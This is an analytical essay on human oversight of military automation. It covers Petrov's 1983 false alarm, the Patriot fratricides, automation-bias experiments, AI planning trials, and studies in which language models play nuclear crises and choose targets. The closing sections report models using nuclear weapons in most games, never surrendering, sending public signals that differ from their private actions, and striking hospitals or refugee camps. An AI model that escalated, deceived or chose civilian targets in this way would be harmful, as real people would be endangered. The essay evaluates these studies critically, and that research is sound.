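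The Soviet search for signs of an attack faced its hardest case in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Moscow had told its officers that nuclear consultations within NATO were probably a stage of immediate preparation for an attack, and a rehearsal was meant to resemble such preparation. Recognizing the activity as an exercise did not rule out an attack, because Soviet planners expected a real one to begin under cover of an exercise. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence flights and put some air units on 30-minute readiness. The alert ended on 11 November, the exercise's last day.

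Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that these leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The Board thought the agencies were far too confident, though it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. It wanted analysts to give each plausible explanation two weights, one for the chance that it was correct and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The same reasoning applies to setting the threshold for a strike. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought Soviet leaders were probably not afraid and still have advised caution, because provoking a frightened nuclear power would have been worse than being needlessly careful.

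### The false alarm of September 1983

Six weeks before Able Archer, a different Soviet system gave a more direct warning. Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty checking satellite warnings in a bunker south of Moscow when a siren sounded and his screen showed an American missile launch, then four more. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov telephoned headquarters and correctly reported a malfunction.

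Petrov had several reasons to doubt the screen. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that he believed the United States would begin a war with a massive strike, so five missiles made no sense to him. The satellites had joined the warning system only that year, and Chatham House says he knew from experience how patchy Soviet early warning was. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, which struck him as suspiciously clean. Other operators also told him they had registered no missiles.

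That last reason may have been weaker than it sounds. Soviet ground radars could detect incoming warheads only about 15 minutes before they landed, so they would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. If the operators were watching such radars, the lack of a detection proved little. The argument from five missiles was better because it did not depend on any sensor.

Petrov told both the BBC and TIME that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. At even odds, the sensible choice is to avoid the worse mistake, and he told TIME that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Base rates suggest that, if anything, he overestimated the chance of a real attack. Suppose such a system raises one convincing false alarm every ten years, while real attacks come once a century. Ten out of eleven alarms will then be false, regardless of the reliability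 shown on the screen.

Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, which registered the glare as rocket flames. They call this a guess, but the Soviet response supports it. The next year Moscow apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that a single reflection could not cause a false alarm on both.

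Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Several levels of command stood above him, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before retaliating. According to Chatham House, if he had confirmed the alarm, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command that readied the system for a launch order. Afterward he received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook, and he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that the authorities had rushed into service.

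### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defense system whose computer classifies objects in the sky, for example as aircraft or a type of missile, and displays them as symbols. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired and killed both men aboard the Tornado. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that the system made only 11 engagements in the Iraq campaign, so these two made up 18 percent of the total.

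That 18 percent is a share of shots, and with so few shots the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent. A tiny false-positive rate per flight could also produce that share, because allied aircraft flew thousands of missions and hostile missiles were rare. Nobody had told crews how often a "missile" symbol was wrong, which they needed to know when they saw one.

Patriot operators generally have a few seconds to veto an engagement, according to Bode and Watts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew that fired on the Tornado had longer, about one minute. The inquiry also found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have given them new evidence, but it would also have seemed suicidal, because the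 symbol showed a missile coming directly at them.

The battery's crew made one check, an electronic "identification friend or foe" query to the aircraft, and received no reply. But the lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria for recognizing a hostile missile, so the check added little to the classification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. A second, unencrypted set of codes might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded them into the battery. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown that the aircraft was a friendly one returning.

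Bode and Watts concentrate on the relation between the crew and the machine. The Army knew before the war that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but it promised a technical fix instead of explaining the weakness to operators. It had also become so confident in the automatic mode that it cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. The person who made the call on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. From such cases Bode and Watts derive three conditions for meaningful control:

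1. Operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak.
2. They understand the situation around them.
3. They are able to scrutinize the system's output instead of over-trusting it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these, but it is hard to blame their individual judgment. They followed the rules of engagement, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system without teaching them to spot false alarms. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars*, a CNAS report, that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the mistake further back to a gap between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. The British inquiry is consistent with both explanations, since it also blames flight routes, radio codes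 and criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles that were based on missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

After the shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the Air Force before engaging. Ballistic missiles arrive so fast that this remedy "took Patriot out of the fight", in the phrase Bode and Watts quote.

### Raven Sentry

The US Army used Raven Sentry to forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan until the withdrawal of 2021. Thomas Spahr, an Army intelligence officer who served there, described the model in *Raven Sentry* (2024), and The Economist covered it the same year in *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*. It drew on news, social media, commercial satellite images and records of past attacks, some from the Soviet occupation of the 1980s. It also used data on weather and moonlight, because insurgents preferred to attack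 on dry, dark nights that were not too cold.

By late 2020 the software was reportedly about 70 percent accurate, meaning that an attack followed about 70 percent of the time when the software gave one its highest probabilities, of 80 to 90 percent. It was therefore somewhat overconfident. The 70 percent figure also counts any attack that a warning deterred as a false alarm, and it leaves out the attacks that the software missed. If insurgents made 100 attacks and the software issued 20 top warnings, 14 of them correct, it would score 70 percent but would have given no top warning of the other 86 attacks. In a district that insurgents attacked in seven weeks out of ten, someone who predicted an attack every week would score the same. Spahr made a more useful comparison when he judged the software about as accurate as human analysts but much faster.

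The Army trained analysts to question Raven Sentry's warnings and compare them with other intelligence. A false warning that led only to more surveillance wasted a few hours, whereas the Patriot's false warning led to two deaths within a minute. This account comes from an officer of the mission that used Raven Sentry, who had reason to be pleased with the tool. Judging whether the training worked would require knowing how many false warnings and how many true ones the analysts rejected.

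### Why some warnings did less harm

Distrusting a machine can kill people, as trusting one did in the Patriot case. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, disregarded correct readings from its own system and shot down an Iranian airliner. Petrov was helped by an argument about how wars begin, which did not depend on the satellites. The Patriot crew had a symbol and a silent transponder, but the same fault caused both. The London officers also had good reasons for doubt, but their orders gave them an incentive to leave those doubts out of their reports.

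The danger of waiting mattered at least as much. Petrov could call the alarm false without expecting the next missile to hit his own bunker within a minute, and his superiors could still overrule him. The Patriot crew thought it was about to die. Because there are so few cases and they differ in almost every respect, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

The way cases enter the record also exaggerates the value of doubt. Petrov is famous because he doubted an alarm that was false. Soviet false alarms were common, but the officers who correctly dismissed the others are mostly unknown, as are Patriot crews who held their fire. No nuclear attack has occurred since early-warning systems were built, so the record contains no case of an officer wrongly dismissing one.

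Routine records would be a better guide than records of famous incidents, and they existed for the Patriot. Its identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and there had been reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2005, a Pentagon advisory panel wrote that it was puzzled why these problems had never led to a robust fix.

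## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Unlike researchers who work from archives, experimenters can decide how often the machine is wrong, give similar advice to hundreds of people and count every mistake. But experiments are less realistic, because no lives are at stake and few participants are officers.

### Two opposite errors

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept bad advice, and what psychologists call "algorithm aversion" leads them to reject good advice. Suppose software labels 100 buildings as military or civilian and gets 80 right. Three reviewers each go through all the labels and accept or reverse each one.

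| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | Reviewer who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 76 | 64 | 80 |
| Good advice rejected | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Bad advice accepted | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Bad advice rejected | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement with the software | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Correct final labels | 92 | 68 | 80 |

The careful reviewer and the random one agree with the software equally often, but the random one makes four times as many mistakes of each kind. The reviewer who accepts everything does better than the random one but worse than the careful one. An army therefore can't tell how well its officers use the software if it knows only how often they follow it.

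Agreement also includes cases where the reviewer would have reached the same conclusion alone. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) therefore defines an acceptance rate using only cases where the person's own judgment differed from the machine's. To separate the two errors, researchers must also know which advice was right, so they need the person's first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer.

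### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. In most rounds a team member then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers described the team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They randomized whether the advice was right.

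People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People with a little knowledge of AI may have learned enough to be impressed by it without yet recognizing its limits.

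Few participants were at the upper end of this curve. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose highest score was about 0.9. The switching rate also can't show whether the most knowledgeable people had better judgment or were merely more stubborn. A supplementary analysis suggests better judgment, at least among people with poor practice scores. In that group, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose with AI background, from around 50 to nearly 70 percent.

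A bigger problem is that most participants were bad at the task. On average they identified 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment is weak evidence that people abandon sound judgment for a machine. Participants with perfect practice scores switched to the AI's answer in 18 percent of rounds, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

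### Random advice about simulated strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found more striking deference in two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 students and the other with 423 people online. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered it carrying, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

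The robot disagreed at random in half of the trials. When it did, the students reversed their first answers 58 percent of the time and the online participants 67 percent. Accuracy in these trials fell from 72 to 54 percent among the students. Among the online participants it fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Most of the robot's objections were wrong because the participants' first answers were usually right.

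Random agreement also did some harm, because people who heard the robot agree became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave them no information. The robot's appearance made little difference, which matters for targeting software because it has no humanlike form. People reversed themselves in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, and in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

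Whether the participants trusted the robot too much depends partly on what they could have known. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they never learned whether any answer was right, so they could not discover that it was guessing. The online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves. People who believe that a partner saw more clearly have good reason to defer when unsure, and the participants who reversed their answers had been less confident than those who did not. But they were wrong to credit the robot with a skill it had never shown. They were somewhat more cautious about killing, since they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

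Horowitz and Kahn's 23 percent is a share of all rounds with advice, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. When a question has two possible answers, random advice contradicts a person's answer about half the time. If people switched only when the adviser contradicted them, they switched in roughly 46 percent of disagreements, which is not so far from the students' 58 percent.

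### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Studies of military participants have since made the evidence less one-sided. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the aircraft task in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

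Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain the difference. The cadets also identified 77 percent of practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The estimates adjust for practice scores, so skill at recognizing aircraft probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a West Point education.

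The cadets seemed no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. According to the paper, they rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of all these rounds, and the civilians did so in 45 percent. These rates are probably a poor measure of distrust, because the paper apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. By chance, the cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the paper analyzes 516. A cadet who was right, heard correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

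*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, provides better evidence of aversion. It reports experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was larger when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

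This is the most relevant sample so far, and the result counts against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But the study compares soldiers' reactions to two sources of advice and does not measure whether their decisions were correct. Suppose 30 of 100 proposed strikes are unlawful, and soldiers approve 90 when an officer proposes them and 80 when software does. These soldiers are averse to software, but at least 10 of the 80 strikes they approve on its advice are unlawful. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 20-second reviews that insiders reported from Gaza, unless those reviews were due more to pressure from commanders than to trust in the software.

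In Australia in 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports that the labels had no significant effect in either direction. The scenes were fairly simple, and participants felt confident about what they could see for themselves. An officer who has only a blurred drone image would have less reason for confidence. The Australian Army Research Centre warns against concluding that the technology will have no effect in real battles.

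People may also follow advice on questions that have no agreed answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

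The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. After hearing advice, 49 percent of the robot's group and 48 percent of the human's group changed their minds. But the human's group had only 21 cadets, so the true difference could be as large as 26 percentage points in either direction. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they heard the question twice.

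Much of the disagreement among these studies may come from how sure people were before they received advice. Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to create doubt, while the Australian scenes left little doubt. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured this relationship directly in a study unrelated to war. People who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the most confident. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and hard questions may have caused both the low confidence and the reliance. Still, the result suggests that a label such as "command post" will influence an officer most when she has little other evidence about the building.

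### Remedies with and without measured effects

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people relied more on a facial-recognition system when they had less time to look at the faces. The 129 participants judged whether two faces, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, belonged to the same person, and then saw the system's decision. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft. Both experiments limited how well people could see the evidence, so they don't show what happens when an officer has a full file but only seconds to rule on a recommendation.

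Extra review time may help less if the reviewer is tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve performance even during participants' alert hours. Fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms. An army that staffs its review desks around the clock would have to allow for this effect of fatigue.

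Telling people how thoroughly an adviser has been tested can also change their behavior. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets could not have known this and reacted sensibly to what they were told, but they would have reacted the same way to a supplier's exaggeration. A testing history also differs from a score such as 0.87, which describes one building.

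In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between human and machine advice. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. The measured change in approval may well be an improvement if soldiers had been rejecting good advice. To show that explanations improve control, researchers would also have to find that soldiers reject more wrong targets. A plausible explanation could make a wrong target more convincing, and Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

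*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 32 intelligence analysts in which training improved their ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The participants were professionals, which is rare in this field, but they judged the images without advice from a machine. The trial supports teaching analysts to examine evidence, though it did not test whether they would then overrule software when they should.

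Having people judge before they see the machine's answer is the remedy that best fits the theories of human control. All participants judged first in the experiments with aircraft, drone strikes, faces and the imaginary war. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helps. Judging first is clearly not enough to stop people from deferring to the machine, since Holbrook's participants abandoned most of the first judgments that the robot contradicted.

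Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in advice about healthy meals. For decisions about strikes, the measures are still only a recommendation. Recording the judgment a person makes before seeing the advice would at least give an army one of the facts it needs to count both kinds of error.

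### Public attitudes in nine countries

Unlike these experiments, surveys measure which military uses of AI people consider appropriate. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1 to 7, including analyzing satellite images, identifying targets for air strikes and a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

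That last use received the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. In all nine countries, people preferred nonlethal uses to lethal ones. Support for military AI rose most strongly with the belief that AI benefits society, and was higher among people more willing to use military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may consider military AI necessary because rivals are developing it.

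People in the survey objected most to software killing without a human decision, but their answers can't show whether a human decision prevents mistakes. They were told that AI would suggest attack options, but not how long an officer would have to review them or how often the software would be wrong. Someone who sincerely wants humans to decide can still defer to a robot that is guessing. In the West Point comparison, attitudes toward AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, although the analysis was too small to rule out a modest connection.

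### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Because their settings are artificial, these experiments may overstate or understate how much people defer to machines in real operations. Students and online volunteers may defer more than officers who know their sensors and their enemy. But they have less reason to agree with a machine than a tired reviewer with a long queue does. The prospect of real victims could make people more careful, as the Israeli results on collateral damage suggest, but fear of an attack could make them less careful, as it may have done with the Patriot crew that thought a missile was coming at it.

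Another difference is the reliability of the advice, which was wrong about half the time in both the aircraft and the drone experiments. People who use a system that is nearly always right may stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. A session of ten or twelve trials could therefore underestimate how often an experienced user would miss a rare mistake.

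The participants also answered to researchers, who had no target quotas to meet. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes will follow even if no individual soldier is biased. They propose experiments with teams to test this. Their design also can't detect one of the two forms of automation bias, which is failing to act when a machine gives no warning.

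These experiments also do not test what happens when options never reach the commander, a problem that a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes from automation bias. The participants who identified aircraft always saw both possible answers. To test the effect of missing options, researchers could give some officers a full list of responses and others a list without "wait", then count how many in the second group ask to wait anyway.

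## Exercises and simulated wars

In most experiments on machine advice, people judged one label or recommendation at a time. A military staff needs whole plans, and armed forces have begun to test whether software can write them. These trials involve no real combat, so testers can run the same battle many times and compare people's plans with a machine's. Researchers have also had language models play heads of government in invented crises to see how the models might reason in a real one.

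### How a language model drafts a plan

COA-GPT is an experimental planning system from the US Army's research laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe how it turns a commander's request into orders:

1. Standing instructions tell a language model that it assists a commander. They include a few lines of doctrine, such as the names of the main forms of maneuver, and require an order for every friendly unit.
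2. The commander supplies the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of each unit on both sides.
3. The model writes a course of action with a name, a summary and one order per unit. It can order a unit to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.
4. The commander sees the plan as arrows on a map, types corrections and gets a new version within seconds.
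5. Once the commander approves a plan, a simulator plays it out several times and reports the results.

The model has no orders to hold ground or withdraw, so its designers largely decided in advance that every plan would be an attack.

The test used a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back over a bridge. A force that got every unit across, destroyed the whole enemy and lost half its own units would score 250 out of a possible 330. Whoever set the scoring rules chose to give friendly and enemy units the same value and to leave civilians out of the score.

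The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent lower on average than a human expert. It had received two corrections from a commander, both of which Goecks and Waytowich had decided in advance. The second specified which unit should take a particular bridge and how to divide most of the other units to attack the enemy's artillery. This correction already contained much of a plan, so the improvement from the corrections mainly shows that the model followed instructions well.

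COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the older AI methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because its units kept to their first orders until the battle ended, while the expert could redirect units throughout. The model received the position of every enemy unit, and most of the enemy waited in fixed positions, which made planning easier. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, which the text version used. A current model would probably plan better, but its plans would still depend on what the commander knew about the enemy.

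### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested planning software with working crews in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three trials in 2025. After the first, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people. It published more detail about the other two.

| | Second trial, July 2025 | Third trial, September 2025 |
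|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for an identified target | Plan a series of actions, such as a long-range strike |
| People | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, 48 percent of options workable |
| Machines | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, 97 percent workable for the best system |

The second trial's figures come from Robert Claude, a major general in the Space Force. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in speed from them. General Claude added that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds. An officer who didn't know both the weapon and the weather would probably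 miss such a mistake.

The official account sounds more positive. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, because people also produce many plans that don't work. Henley adds that one algorithm gave valid recommendations 70 percent of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

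Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, attributes the third trial's 97 percent to the best system, and seven teams took part. The highest of seven scores probably overstates how good that system is. If all seven systems produced workable plans 85 percent of the time, and judges rated 30 plans from each, there would be a 29 percent chance of at least one system scoring 97 percent or better. Luck of this kind could not plausibly raise a system's score from the crews' 48 percent to 97, so the best system probably did beat the crews. But Henley does not say how many plans the judges rated or whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

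The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The mistake General Claude had described was therefore less likely to occur in the trial with the impressive score.

Neither set of figures shows how often plans were workable when officers had corrected a machine's draft, although the Air Force intends to use the tools that way. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the drafts "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

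*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes the program's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that decision-making was again much faster in a May 2026 trial, though the analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, after another trial that summer, the trial's research lead said a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's attention.

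### Whether more options mean more choice

Ohlund thinks a long list of options gives commanders more freedom. A bomber may be able to attack from several directions, and each route has its own risks and needs different support. Software can work out all of them, so a commander whose first route closes already has a second.

The figures from the third trial partly support him. If the plans succeed or fail independently, three plans from people would include at least one workable plan 86 percent of the time, and ten plans from the best machine would almost certainly include one. However, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one of the machine's ten plans won't work, and the commander has to identify any unworkable ones.

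Tools can produce much longer lists. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who gave each solution one minute could read 16 of the 300 in the time the human staff took to write three. She would not see the other 284, so her choice would depend largely on the order of the list.

A large number of options can also hide a lack of variety. Ten weapons, ten routes and three starting times make 300 combinations, all of them attacks on the same target. The second trial covered only the choice of weapon to destroy a target already identified, so leaving the target alone was not an option. To find out whether software widens a commander's choice, a tester would count the plans that differ in target, timing or purpose, and ignore those that only swap one aircraft for another. COA-GPT's instructions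 require its plans to differ significantly, but in the published tests it was asked for one plan at a time, so this was never checked.

### Scarlet Dragon and the 20-person cell

In the exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven, soldiers start with basic simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets, according to Probasco. Developers take part and improve the software in 90-day cycles. The series is still running, and *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes a December 2025 exercise that tested drones and defenses against drones while troops shared targeting data through Maven.

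Probasco's statement that about 20 people using Maven matched the 2003 cell may count staff differently for the two cells. She writes that the older cell "benefitted from" more than two thousand staff members, which may include people who supported it from elsewhere, while the 20 are only those inside the new cell. At least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped develop the software. If 21 companies each had ten people working on it, the new total would be 230, and the reduction in staff would shrink from a hundredfold to about ninefold. Those developers can serve many cells at once, so a large army would still need far fewer people.

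Probasco also does not define "matched", which could refer to the number of targets, the speed or the share of hits. She relied on interviews with people who had built, used or overseen the system, and on watching one development exercise. Practice targets on a firing range lack the features that made targeting hard in Iraq, such as families living next door.

Army leaders want a targeting cell to make a thousand decisions an hour, counting the targets it dismisses as well as those it chooses. Exercises could therefore test the cell's judgment as well as its speed. The Corps could mix civilian sites and decoys into the practice targets, then publish how many of them the cell correctly dismissed at 100 decisions an hour and at 1,000.

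### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Planning tools receive their mission from somebody else, but researchers have given language models far wider powers by letting them play whole governments. In one of the first studies, in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recounts that Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

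Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer test with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and the fear of a first strike. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

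In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation gave the models descriptions of them without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move that it was an accident.

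Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing. When one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

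Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in one game out of six and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. In one of these games, it ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war. Payne suspects that training had made the model reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance, but he can't prove it from outside the company. He also notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

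An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only on problems without time pressure would have thought it cautious. Advisory software can also create a kind of deadline, for example when a screen offers strikes in 4, 12 and 20 minutes. Testers can give a model the same problem with and without a deadline and see whether its recommendation changes.

The nuclear rates are a poor guide to what a model would advise a real government. Every game ended with a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable, so a model that acted recklessly may have been playing its role well. No people played the same game for comparison, and they might also use nuclear weapons in a simulation to avoid losing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models, and the newer ones may not play the same way.

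### A benchmark for unlawful targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used a similar design to examine which targets models choose. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have also superseded. In each simulation, six unnamed nations, all run by the same model, fought an air war for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" ones such as a bridge or a power station. Each model ran 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

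| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

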